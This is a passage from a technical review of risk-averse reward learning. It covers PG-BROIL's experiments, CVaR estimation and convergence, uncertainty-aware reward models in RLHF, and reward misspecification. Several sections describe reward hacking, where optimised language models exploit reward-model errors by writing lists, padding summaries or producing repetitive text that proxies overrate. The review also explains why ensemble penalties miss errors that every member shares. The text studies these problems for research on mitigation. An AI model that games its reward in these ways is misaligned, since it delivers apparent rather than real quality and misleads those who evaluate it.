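The other three experiments infer the reward from ranked demonstrations, using Bayesian REX to sample the posterior. In TrashBot, a robot has to pick up rubbish in a white area without straying into the grey border. One of the researchers drove the robot by remote control to produce three pairs of trajectories, and marked the better one in each pair. The reward is a weighted sum of three yes-or-no features: being in the white area, being in the grey area and picking up a piece of rubbish.

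The Reacher task now includes a change of environment. The agent learns from five comparisons in which the arm never goes near the red region, then must act in environments where the region sometimes lies between the arm and the target. The reward has two features, one for being at the target and one for being in the red region.

Javed and colleagues compared PG-BROIL with five other methods. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's actions. GAIL trains a policy until a classifier can't tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's, and RAIL is a version of GAIL that guards against bad luck. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses the single most likely reward function, while the Bayesian REX agent optimises the posterior mean. The results are averages with standard deviations, from ten random seeds for TrashBot and three for Reacher:

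| Method | TrashBot: pieces collected | TrashBot: steps in grey area | Reacher: steps in red region | Reacher: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 | 11.3 ± 27.4 | 39.9 ± 62.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 | 2.3 ± 1.7 | 5.1 ± 13.0 |
| RAIL | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 | 2.1 ± 1.2 | 4.6 ± 27.0 |
| Preference-based | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 2.7 | 28.4 ± 37.7 | 16.8 ± 30.4 |
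| Bayesian REX | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 94.5 ± 70.1 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 1.7 ± 7.2 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |

Bayesian REX is the most informative comparison for PG-BROIL because it uses the same kind of posterior without the risk term. In TrashBot, the mean reward gave about equal weight to being in the white area and picking up rubbish. Javed and colleagues argue that this left the robot with little incentive to collect anything. PG-BROIL gave extra weight to sampled reward functions that penalised the white area, under which the robot could do well only by collecting rubbish.

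However, the rubbish lies inside the white area, so a robot can collect it without giving up any reward for staying there. A perfect optimiser would therefore have collected the rubbish under the mean reward too. The risk term may have helped mainly by making the problem easier to learn, since it reduced the steady reward for staying in the white area. The correction was also mild, since the best λ was 0.8, which at α = 0.95 raises the weight of the worst of 20 hypotheses from 5% to 24%.

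PG-BROIL looks less safe in a second set of TrashBot results, in the appendix. With the same amount of training, it collected 9.2 pieces but spent 2.04 ± 5.94 steps in the grey area, compared with 0.1 in the main results. GAIL with 82 times as much training spent 0.35 steps there but collected only 3.3 pieces.

In Reacher, PG-BROIL clearly spent less time in the red region than Bayesian REX did. Their times at the target differed by only about 1.4 standard errors, even if we treat the 300 episodes from the three seeds as independent. GAIL and RAIL avoided the red region nearly as well as PG-BROIL, but they hardly ever reached the target.

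The red region plays the same role here as lava does in inverse reward design. No demonstration touched it, and its weight ranged from −1 to +1 across the posterior. If the prior treats positive and negative weights alike, the true posterior mean is zero. The estimated mean was positive, so the Bayesian REX agent had a spurious reason to enter the region. According to the appendix, the researchers reduced the posterior to 20 samples, so a positive estimate could easily arise by chance. Some of the gap between the two methods may therefore come from a noisy estimate of the mean, which more samples would have corrected without any risk criterion.

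The last experiment used the Atari game Boxing, with three comparisons and three features: hitting the opponent, getting hit and staying away. PG-BROIL scored 23.9 ± 13.5 over three seeds, and the best of the five other methods scored 1.7 ± 5.3. The mean reward gave a high weight to landing hits, so the agent trained on it stayed close to the opponent and also got hit.

For TrashBot and Boxing, the published figures are for the best λ tried. Picking the best one requires knowing how well each policy performs under the true reward, which an agent with an uncertain reward can't observe. The settings ranged from 0.15 in Reacher to 0.8 in TrashBot, so there is no obvious default.

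The experiments scaled up control far more than reward inference. The policies were neural networks acting in continuous environments, but the learned rewards had only two or three weights, on features the researchers designed by hand. Javed and colleagues leave learning from screen images to future work.

### Estimating the tail from a few samples

The fewer samples there are in the tail, the less accurate the estimated CVaR. Suppose a policy's return across the posterior is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the samples are independent. The table gives the standard error of each estimate from 2,000 samples:

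| Quantity | Samples in the tail | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | – | 0.022 |
| CVaR at α = 0.95 | 100 | 0.055 |
| CVaR at α = 0.99 | 20 | 0.10 |

With 20 samples, the estimated CVaR at α = 0.95 is the lowest return. This estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.53 and is too high on average, at −1.87 compared with the true CVaR of −2.06.

A small sample can also miss a rare hypothesis completely, as with the worst-sample planner in inverse reward design. A hypothesis with a probability of 1% is absent from 20 independent samples 82% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.1% is absent from 2,000 samples about 13% of the time. PG-BROIL draws its list of hypotheses once, before training, so running more rollouts can't add a missing one.

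There was little reason to use so few sampled hypotheses in these experiments. When the reward is linear in its features, the algorithm needs to estimate the policy's feature totals only once per batch, so scoring 2,000 hypotheses takes little more computation than scoring 20. Scoring many hypotheses takes far more computation when each is a separate neural network that has to process every recorded state.

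PG-BROIL also accepts unequal probabilities, so a user could search for rare, damaging hypotheses and add them to the list with small pᵢ instead of waiting for the random walk to find them.

### Variance when the reward is known

Most recent work on CVaR gradients concerns aleatoric risk, where the reward is known and the tail consists of the unluckiest runs. A standard method collects a batch of runs and learns only from the worst of them. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes three problems with this method. It discards most of the data (95 of every 100 runs at the 5% level). It never learns from its best runs, which researchers call "blindness to success". It also weights each bad run by how far its return falls below the threshold, so if the five worst runs all have the same return, all the weights are zero and the policy stops improving.

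*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) quantifies the loss of data. If ε is the share of runs in the tail, only about εN of N runs contribute to the gradient estimate. The true gradient doesn't shrink with ε, so the estimate's relative error is about the same as with a sample of εN runs. At the 5% level, it therefore takes about 20 times as many runs to get the same accuracy as an estimate that uses every run.

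*Return Capping* (2025) keeps every run but caps its return at a threshold. With a threshold of 10, returns of 3, 8, 15 and 40 become 3, 8, 10 and 10. This works because, for the right threshold, the policy with the highest average capped return also has the highest CVaR. A run that reaches the cap still counts as better than a bad one, so the agent can learn from its successes.

Luo and Delage instead use the fact that CVaR is an average of quantiles. A quantile of the total return has a recursive formula, which lets their method learn from all the runs. They blend the gradient from this formula with the usual gradient and report much better sample efficiency than the standard method.

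These problems take a different form in PG-BROIL. It uses every rollout, because each one helps to estimate the returns under all the hypotheses, and it makes the actions in a rollout more likely if the rollout does well under the worst hypothesis. At λ = 0, however, it discards information from hypotheses outside the tail. Capping would not recover this information, because the cap would apply to each hypothesis's expected return, and if that return is already above the cap, a small change in the policy doesn't change the capped value. The recursive formula for quantiles doesn't apply either, because reward hypotheses link distant states, as the A and B example showed.

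Measuring a policy's tail accurately remains a problem after training. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) study how to evaluate an already trained policy with a fixed testing budget when the tester can sample different parts of a random process separately. Their method uses a pilot model to estimate how much the uncertainty about each part affects the CVaR, then takes more samples from the parts with the largest effect. With enough data, its error approaches that of the best possible allocation.

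### Convergence

Javed and colleagues don't prove that PG-BROIL converges. Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025) give the closest guarantee, for uncertain transition probabilities, in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*. They use a posterior over an unknown parameter of the environment and minimise a coherent risk measure, such as CVaR, of the policy's loss. The loss can be any convex function of the occupancy vector, such as total cost or the distance between the policy's state visits and an expert's.

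A coherent risk measure can be written as the expected loss under the most pessimistic reweighting of the posterior. To get the gradient, they find this reweighting for the current policy, hold it fixed, and average the gradients for the sampled environments with those weights. For CVaR, the weight is 1/(1 − α) in the tail and zero elsewhere, as in PG-BROIL. Their analysis of CVaR assumes that no single loss value has positive probability at the threshold, which rules out the overweighting described above. Some of it still occurs with a finite sample. For example, with 30 samples and α = 0.9, their printed estimator adds up four samples but divides by three.

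The main theorem assumes that the gradients are bounded and change smoothly, that the unknown parameter lies in a bounded region, and that the algorithm can draw from the posterior and find the pessimistic weights exactly. After T updates with r posterior samples each, the expected size of the remaining gradient is at most of order

1/√T + 1/√r

Halving this bound requires quadrupling both T and r, which takes 16 times as many posterior samples in total. The method is also guaranteed to converge only to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero but the policy may be far from the best one.

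A stronger result isn't available because the problem isn't convex. A policy has a different occupancy vector in each possible environment, which is also why uncertain transitions don't fit into BROIL's linear program. Wang and colleagues prove convergence to the global optimum if the agent keeps collecting data and the posterior narrows to the true environment, but by then no epistemic risk remains. The result would be little help with something like the red region in Reacher, whose weight stays uncertain no matter how many demonstrations avoid it.

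Policy gradients are more promising when only the reward is uncertain, because the soft-robust objective is then concave in the occupancy vector. Wang and colleagues rely on a 2021 theorem under which a stationary point of such an objective is globally optimal if small changes in the occupancy vector correspond one-to-one to small changes in the policy's parameters. This condition is plausible for a table of action probabilities but not for a large neural network, in which many parameter settings produce the same policy. The gradient must also change smoothly, which favours entropic risk over CVaR on a finite list of hypotheses.

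Wang and colleagues tested their method on Frozen Lake, a grid of five by five cells with six holes. The agent doesn't know how often it will slip or how likely it is to escape from a hole on each attempt. The map rewards going round the holes if escape is difficult and going through them if it is easy. The table shows the average cost in the true environment over 50 data sets of five observations each, with standard errors in brackets:

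| Method | True escape probability 0.02 | True escape probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, risk-neutral | 33.89 (0.35) | 10.32 (0.02) |
| Bayesian, CVaR at α = 0.5 | 33.10 (0.13) | 10.52 (0.11) |
| Bayesian, CVaR at α = 0.9 | 32.85 (0.06) | 11.72 (0.36) |
| Plan for the most likely values | 37.06 (0.93) | 11.67 (0.07) |
| Robust Q-learning, best of three settings | 35.22 (0.73) | 11.22 (0.19) |

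When escape was nearly impossible, the most cautious agent came close to the lowest achievable cost of 32.50. But about three-quarters of its advantage over the agent that planned for the most likely values came from averaging over the posterior, which the risk-neutral agent did too. When escape was easy, the cautious agent's cost was 14% higher than the risk-neutral agent's, because it planned for a danger that wasn't there. The main text shows only the first column, and the second is in the appendix. With 50 observations instead of five, the three Bayesian agents' costs differed by less than 0.05 in either environment.

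## Uncertain reward models in language-model training

Developers train language models with a reward model, a neural network with millions or billions of parameters that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. It is much more complicated than the reward functions in PG-BROIL's experiments. The uncertainty in its scores is difficult to measure, and most attempts use far cruder approximations than the posteriors described so far.

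### From comparisons to a score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Training adjusts the reward network's parameters to make the recorded choices as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, which Bayesian REX also uses. This produces a single best-fitting network rather than a posterior.

Developers then look for answers with high scores. The simplest way is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and a program returns the one with the highest score. Alternatively, a policy-gradient algorithm such as PPO changes the language model itself to maximise

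E[r(x, y)] − τ KL

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the original one, and τ is the penalty for moving. In the terms used so far, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is a single action.

Both methods tend to pick answers that the reward model overrates, because an answer can get the highest of many scores either by being good or by benefiting from a large error. If true quality and the errors are independent and have the same normal distribution, half of any gain in score is real on average, so quality keeps rising with n. If the errors have fatter tails than quality, nearly all of the very highest scores are due to large errors, and quality falls back.

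To measure this without hiring people, researchers often use a larger "gold" reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The gold model labels the comparisons that train a smaller proxy, and later grades the answers the proxy selects. The gold score typically rises at first and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*). Researchers call this overoptimisation, or reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold, and lists other possible patterns, such as a decline from the start.

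*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) describes a heavily optimised model that was asked to name a company that gives back to the community. Its answer broke down into repeating phrases like "ensure quality and quality". The proxy reward model scored this answer 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9.

### Estimating the uncertainty

Researchers usually train an ensemble of reward models and treat the spread of their scores as a measure of uncertainty. The members normally start from the same pretrained language model and differ only in the random initialisation of the final layer and the order of the training data. Training many large networks takes a lot of compute, so some researchers share most of the network and train only several small output layers, or heads. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three heads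 on one shared network of 1.3 billion parameters led to gold scores similar to those from three separate networks.

Bayesian methods start from one trained network and ask how far its parameters could move without fitting the comparisons much worse. The Laplace approximation answers this with a normal distribution centred on the trained values, whose width depends on the curvature of the posterior there. Yang and colleagues apply it to LoRA weights, a small set of trainable parameters added to a frozen network. Others apply it only to the last layer, where the score is a weighted sum of features z. The standard deviation of the score is then

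√(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = ρI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and the rejected answer in each comparison, I is the identity matrix, and ρ is the strength of the prior. The formula is a common simplification that leaves out a weight on each comparison. Suppose there are two features, ρ = 1, and the answers in 100 comparisons differ by 1 in the first feature and never in the second. The estimated reward then has a standard deviation of about 0.1 for an answer with z = (1, 0), but still has the prior's standard deviation of 1 for an answer with z = (0, 1). Like Bayesian REX, this method does not measure uncertainty about distinctions that the frozen layers fail to make.

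Some reward models output a variance alongside the score. *RewardUQ* (2026) classifies this variance as aleatoric uncertainty, meaning noise in people's choices, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks data.

*RewardUQ* is also the most systematic comparison of these methods. It covers two kinds of ensemble, a Bayesian last layer, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network to produce varying scores. The networks ranged from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, although the more demanding methods were tested only up to 4 billion. Each method gave every answer an interval of plausible scores, and counted as confident about a comparison if the two intervals didn't overlap. Confident correct comparisons raised a method's ranking, and confident wrong ones lowered it.

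The Bayesian last layer performed best in most settings but did worse than an ensemble of small heads when trained on one of the three datasets. The starting network mattered more than the method. Starting from a network already trained on about 26 million comparisons especially helped the methods that freeze it. However, the study didn't use any of the estimates to train a language model, and it tested them on a fixed benchmark rather than on answers optimised to score highly.

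An earlier paper, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), found that the spread of an ensemble's predictions was a poor guide to where they were wrong. Gleave and Irving trained ensembles on labels from another model, so they knew the correct probability for each comparison. The average predictions were well calibrated overall, but the rank correlation between spread and error was 0.36 at best. Using the spread to decide which comparisons to ask people about was no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they were all fine-tuned from a single pretrained model.

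### Scoring an uncertain answer

A program that has several scores for one answer must combine them into one. Coste and colleagues tested the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Yang and colleagues also tried subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. For a normal posterior, the result equals a CVaR, and subtracting one standard deviation corresponds to α ≈ 0.62.

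*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of these rules are versions of entropic risk. In its formulation, an adversary can change the probabilities of the possible scores, but incurs a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original probabilities. The entropic risk score is the lowest sum of mean score and penalty that the adversary can achieve. For normally distributed scores, it equals the mean minus γ/2 times the variance, where γ is the degree of caution. The mean and the minimum are its limits as γ approaches zero and infinity, respectively.

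Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 1 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the sample variance is 0.71. The rules then give:

| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −0.24 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.24 |
| Entropic risk, γ = 1 | 0.18 |
| Mean minus 2.5 × variance | −1.18 |
| Entropic risk, γ = 5 | −0.68 |
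| CVaR at α = 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Minimum | −1 |

The variance penalty is close to entropic risk at γ = 1, but at γ = 5 it gives a value below −1, lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues note this failure but still recommend the variance penalty by default, because small ensembles give poor estimates of anything more detailed. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative standard error of about 71% if the scores are normally distributed.

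Hahami and colleagues also suggest setting γ to 1/τ, where τ is the weight on the KL penalty in training, so that users have one less parameter to tune. But they acknowledge that the two parameters serve different purposes and needn't match. In their PPO experiments, Coste and colleagues combined a KL weight of 0.01 with a variance multiplier of 0.1. With the same KL weight, Hahami and colleagues' rule would set the multiplier to 50, which is 500 times as high. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments that could show whether such a large penalty works.

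A second derivation in the same paper adds a bonus for uncertainty instead of a penalty. It treats exp(r/τ) as the probability that an answer is "optimal" and averages this over the uncertain score. Neither the bonus nor the penalty follows from maximising expected reward, which requires only the mean score.

All the rules in the table apply to one answer at a time, whereas PG-BROIL applies its criterion to a policy's average return. Taking the minimum for each answer resembles the per-step minimum in Lavaland and is similarly pessimistic. It is also similarly convenient, because the cautious score replaces the usual one and the rest of the training software stays the same. It also prevents a reward model's high scores for some answers from offsetting its low scores for others, which matters if each user cares only about their own answer.

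### A different zero for every prompt

RLHF comparisons are always between answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to a reward model's scores for every answer to one prompt changes none of its predicted preferences. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that each model can therefore have a different zero point for each prompt, which makes the minimum across models meaningless.

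As with the detour and the shortcut, shifting all of one model's scores by a constant can reverse which answer has the higher minimum score, but not which has the higher mean. Penalties on the spread have the same problem. Suppose one model scores answer A at 3 and answer B at 1, and another scores A at 0 and B at 1.5. Adding 5 to the second model's scores reduces the gap between the two models from 3 to 2 for A, but raises it from 0.5 to 5.5 for B.

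Eisenstein and colleagues address this problem by adding a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each comparison. This pulls the average of the two scores towards zero during training, so the models share roughly the same zero point for each prompt. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty for its ensembles and calls it crucial but often overlooked. The problem doesn't arise when people rate single answers, for example as factual or not, because the rating fixes the level of the score.

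With this choice of zero point, the scores for two answers to the same prompt centre on zero even if both answers are terrible, so a score of zero doesn't mean the same quality from one prompt to the next. This is harmless when choosing between answers to the same prompt, but it would matter for a program that refused to answer when scores were low.

Another solution is to subtract each model's score for a reference answer to the same prompt, as BROIL's baseline regret does with the demonstrator's return. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) instead compares the policy with the best policy for each plausible reward, so any constant added to the scores of all the answers to a prompt cancels. The method minimises the largest regret over all reward distributions within a certain distance of the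 estimated one. In practice, it adds a sampled bonus to the reward in a standard policy-gradient algorithm.

### Do ensembles prevent overoptimisation?

The most favourable results come from Coste and colleagues. They trained ensembles of five reward models, each with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to optimise a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. The gold model had 7 billion parameters. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the training labels, because human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time.

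The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 sampled answers for each of 1,000 prompts. The ensembles' final gold scores were higher than the average score from using a single 44-million-parameter reward model, by about 30% with correct labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's minimum or penalising its variance led to no overoptimisation with either kind of label, but using its mean did when the labels were noisy.

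Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Using the ensemble's minimum score or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only in combination with a KL penalty, for which a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which clearly lowered the final gold score. With noisy labels, the spread of the ensemble's scores grew by a factor of about 2.5 when training maximised the mean, but by only 20% with the variance penalty.

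Yang and colleagues found a similar benefit from the Laplace approximation, using a 70-million-parameter reward model and the same number of samples per prompt. Penalising uncertainty reduced overoptimisation with a single reward model, and combining the approximation with an ensemble worked better than the ensemble alone. They state in their conclusion that the method also works in reinforcement learning, but their results section covers only best-of-n.

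The formula for the combined method is hard to justify. It averages the ensemble members' scores and treats their errors as independent, so the average of five members with equal variances has one-fifth of that variance. It also leaves out the disagreement between the members' central scores, which is what an ensemble usually contributes to a penalty.

Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with comparisons made by people. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared pretraining. For summaries of Reddit posts, they measured how often a larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the original language model. At the largest size, this happened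 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a shared-pretraining ensemble and 90% with a separate-pretraining ensemble.

The rule for combining scores mattered less than which models were in the ensemble. Taking the mean usually gave the best or nearly the best results, and taking the minimum did worse overall, which differs from Coste and colleagues' results. The deliberately wrong labels may explain part of the difference, since penalising disagreement helps most when disagreement makes up much of the error. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the minimum does badly when an ensemble is small or its members are correlated, because it ignores every score except the lowest.

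Reinforcement learning also led to overoptimisation in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Overoptimisation was rarest with separate pretraining, but even then the judge's score sometimes fell during training. They found more overoptimisation when they switched to a judge that had not been trained on the same comparisons. A judge trained on the same data probably shares some of the ensemble's mistakes, so the 90% figure may be too favourable.

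### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific changes in the optimised models' answers. A model trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the comparisons were lists and people had shown no preference for them. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts. A model trained to write factual summaries of news articles learned to write shorter ones with fewer numbers, which gave it fewer chances to make errors. All the members of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so disagreement among them did not reveal the problem.

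A little algebra shows why larger ensembles don't solve this. Suppose each member's error has variance s², of which a share c comes from a mistake common to all members and the rest is independent. The error in the average score of K members has variance

s² (c + (1 − c)/K)

and the variance between members is only (1 − c)s². With c = 0.8 and five members, averaging reduces the error variance from s² to 0.84s², and 95 more members would reduce it only to 0.802s². The variance between members is 0.2s², less than a quarter of the variance of the error in their average. A variance penalty based on this figure would be more than four times too small. At c = 1, the members agree perfectly, and the penalty disappears however large the error is.

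In the more general analysis of *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), disagreement between evaluators gives information only about the errors that differ between them, and adding correlated evaluators contributes votes but little information. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a more positive result. It bounds the gap between an optimised model's performance under the proxy reward and under the true reward by the distance between the two rewards, then derives how fast averaging more reward models helps. But averaging brings the proxy closer to the true reward only if the models' errors cancel.

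Building an ensemble from different kinds of model should reduce the errors its members share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tried this on school mathematics problems with four evaluators from different families, including one based on the model being trained. The reward was the average log-probability that the evaluators assigned to the answer "Yes" when judging a solution. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. These evaluators had not been trained on human comparisons. The experiment also used only their average, so a minimum or a penalty might have done better. Still, the result shows that models from four families can share weaknesses that training can exploit.

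### Penalising the unfamiliar

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members share mistakes because they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data, even though they tend to disagree about close decisions between familiar answers. A penalty based on how unusual an answer is could therefore work when one based on disagreement fails.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives such a penalty. Let h be the features of an answer and Σ the covariance of the features across answers from the language model before reinforcement learning. Suppose that the weights on the features may be wrong by any vector Δ that satisfies ΔᵀΣΔ ≤ B. In the worst case, the error lowers the score by

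√B · √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h)

This has the same form as the Bayesian last layer's standard deviation, with Σ in place of H. The penalty grows when an answer has features that the original model rarely produced. It can grow without disagreement among several reward models, but only if the features capture what is unusual about the answer.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to best-of-n. It uses random network distillation, in which one network learns to imitate the outputs of another with fixed random weights. The imitation error is small on familiar inputs and large on unfamiliar ones, so it can serve as a penalty. On school mathematics problems with up to 512 samples, combining the reward and the penalty with a weight of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 outperformed using either alone for most values of n. The combination was also less prone to reward hacking than several other ways of softening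 the selection.

The drawback is that an unusual answer may be much better than the usual ones. A KL penalty has the same problem, since it discourages every departure from the original model regardless of quality. To avoid this, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PET, a method that fine-tunes the reward model itself to be pessimistic and then optimises the language model without a KL penalty. On the Reddit summarisation task, the resulting model had a high KL divergence from the original and still performed well. This is evidence, although from a single task, that a good pessimistic reward can replace a penalty on departing from the original model.

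Other recent methods define a set of possible rewards directly. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against every proxy whose correlation with the true reward is high enough. This set has an advantage over an ensemble because it can include errors that none of the trained networks makes. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) makes both reward fitting and policy optimisation robust, using sets of distributions within a given total-variation distance. Like the earlier robust methods, both require choosing the size of the set instead of a posterior.

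*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that ensembles require too much computation to run while training large language models. Its reward model predicts quantiles of the reward, and conformal prediction uses held-out examples to adjust the width of the interval between them. Rewards with wider intervals then have less influence on training. Conformal prediction normally guarantees how often the intervals contain the true value, provided new examples resemble the held-out ones. Reinforcement learning changes the distribution of answers, so the guarantee may not hold for the answers that matter most.

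### CVaR over answers instead of rewards

Several papers use CVaR to train language models, but mostly for purposes other than handling uncertainty in the reward model. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses policy gradients to raise the average return of the worst answers under an existing reward model. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) does the same for the worst share of a model's possible answers to each prompt. *RiskPO* (2025) applies related criteria to tasks in which a program can check the answer. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes ICVaR-RLHF, which penalises the worst few per cent of outcomes.

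All of these concern aleatoric risk, because the reward is known and the variation comes from the model's answers. They don't protect against a mistaken reward. If the reward model overrates lists, every list gets a high score and stays out of the low-score tail. Training may even encourage lists, since they reliably avoid low scores.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) comes closer to combining the two kinds of risk. It estimates a linear reward from comparisons, some of which an adversary may have reversed, and gives the planner both the estimate and a confidence set around it. But its CVaR still measures risk across trajectories, and the paper represents uncertainty about the reward with the confidence set rather than a posterior.

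A search of papers from mid-2024 to September 2026 found none that optimises CVaR over a posterior on reward functions for a large language model, but the search was not exhaustive. The nearest match is a 2024 method by Dorka. Hahami and colleagues describe it as learning a distribution of possible rewards for each answer and optimising the lower quantiles. They mention CVaR only as an option for heavy-tailed distributions, where the exponential in entropic risk makes estimates unstable.

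People have used CVaR in a narrow sense since 2023. With five equally weighted reward models, the CVaR of an answer's score at any α of 0.8 or more is the lowest of the five scores. But this is a very coarse tail, and the five models are not strictly draws from a posterior. The criterion also applies to single answers, not to the policy as a whole.

The missing experiment looks feasible. With a Bayesian last layer, one could draw 2,000 weight vectors and score an answer under all of them with little extra computation, because the large network has to process the answer only once. PG-BROIL could then compute the policy's average return under each sample and find the tail. To fix the zero points, one would subtract the score of a reference answer to each prompt under the same sample. If the posterior is normal, the earlier formula gives the CVaR as the mean of the policy's average score minus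 a multiple of its standard deviation. This is never lower than the average of the same penalised score over individual answers, because errors on different prompts can partly offset each other. It is not known whether this would work better than the per-answer penalties, and it would still depend on the frozen features representing the mistakes that matter.

### Uncertainty is not disagreement among people

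A posterior over reward functions describes uncertainty about one true reward, but the comparisons in RLHF usually come from many people who may want different things. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one with a reward difference of 2, and the other 30% have the opposite preference with the same strength. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators in the larger group pick the blunt answer 88% of the time and those in the smaller group 12% of the time, so it wins about 65% of comparisons overall. A single reward model fits this with a difference of 0.63, a mild preference that none of the annotators has.

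With enough data, every member of an ensemble will learn the figure of 0.63, and the spread between their predictions will shrink towards zero. This is correct, because more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't change the answer. A reward model that also predicts a variance could still predict a large one. Penalising that variance would steer the language model away from answers people disagree about, which is a different aim from avoiding errors in the reward.

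The distinction also changes what a risk criterion means. If the 30% is the probability that tact is what everyone wants, then maximising the CVaR at α = 0.7 guards against having misunderstood what people want. If 30% of people want tact, the same calculation gives priority to the group that the answer would serve worst, and the justification would have to be fairness rather than distrust of a posterior. Treating the groups' reward scales as comparable would also require further evidence, since the comparisons show only how consistently each group chooses.

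When groups of users disagree, it may be best not to use a single reward, because asking a user a question can settle which group they belong to. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a posterior over the reward from a few examples supplied when the model is in use. If the examples come from one person, the posterior describes uncertainty about that person's reward. Pooled comparisons don't allow this if there is no record of who made them, because a 65% majority could equally come from two groups that disagree or from a single group that finds the choice difficult.

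## When the distribution leaves out the true reward

A risk criterion can't guard against a reward function that the posterior gives little or no weight. The true reward can be missing because none of the permitted reward functions can express the harm, or because the evidence has pushed the posterior towards a wrong reward function.

### No warning in the tail

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method works only if the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. They say that if the robot saw each terrain in Lavaland as red, green and blue colour values, a linear reward probably could not represent what the designer wants.

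Suppose the target is pure yellow, grass is pure green and lava is pure red. A screen makes yellow by adding red and green, so a reward that is a weighted sum of colour values must give the target the sum of the rewards for lava and grass. If the evidence shows that the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, lava has to be worth 1.2. Every hypothesis that fits the evidence then makes lava better than the target, and the CVaR of crossing lava is as high as the mean. With a separate feature for lava, the same evidence would have left the weight on lava at its prior, and the wide spread would have given the planner a reason to avoid lava.

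More evidence can make this kind of error worse. Suppose a person prefers warmer rooms up to 22 degrees and dislikes anything hotter, but the agent assumes that the reward is linear in temperature. If the person only compares temperatures from 15 to 22 degrees, each answer makes the agent more confident that warmer is better. Soon 40 degrees has a higher reward than 22 under every hypothesis the agent considers plausible. If the agent also considered curved reward functions, the same answers would leave it very uncertain about the reward at 40 degrees.

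Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) produced this failure in a simulation for *Active Inverse Reward Design*. The true reward depended on products of features, but the inference allowed only linear rewards. The posterior narrowed, but the agent's regret in new environments stayed high. Ensembles of reward models fail similarly when their members share errors.

The protection that CVaR provides disappears as the posterior narrows. For a normal posterior, CVaR at α = 0.95 is the mean return minus 2.06 standard deviations. The standard deviation typically falls with the square root of the number of answers, so if it is 5 after one answer, it is about 0.5 after 100. The safety margin then shrinks from 10.3 to 1.03, even if the mean return is settling on a value 30 too high. Raising α to 0.999 increases the margin only to 1.7. In the colour example, all the hypotheses assign the same reward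 to lava, so changing α makes no difference.

### Avoiding good surprises

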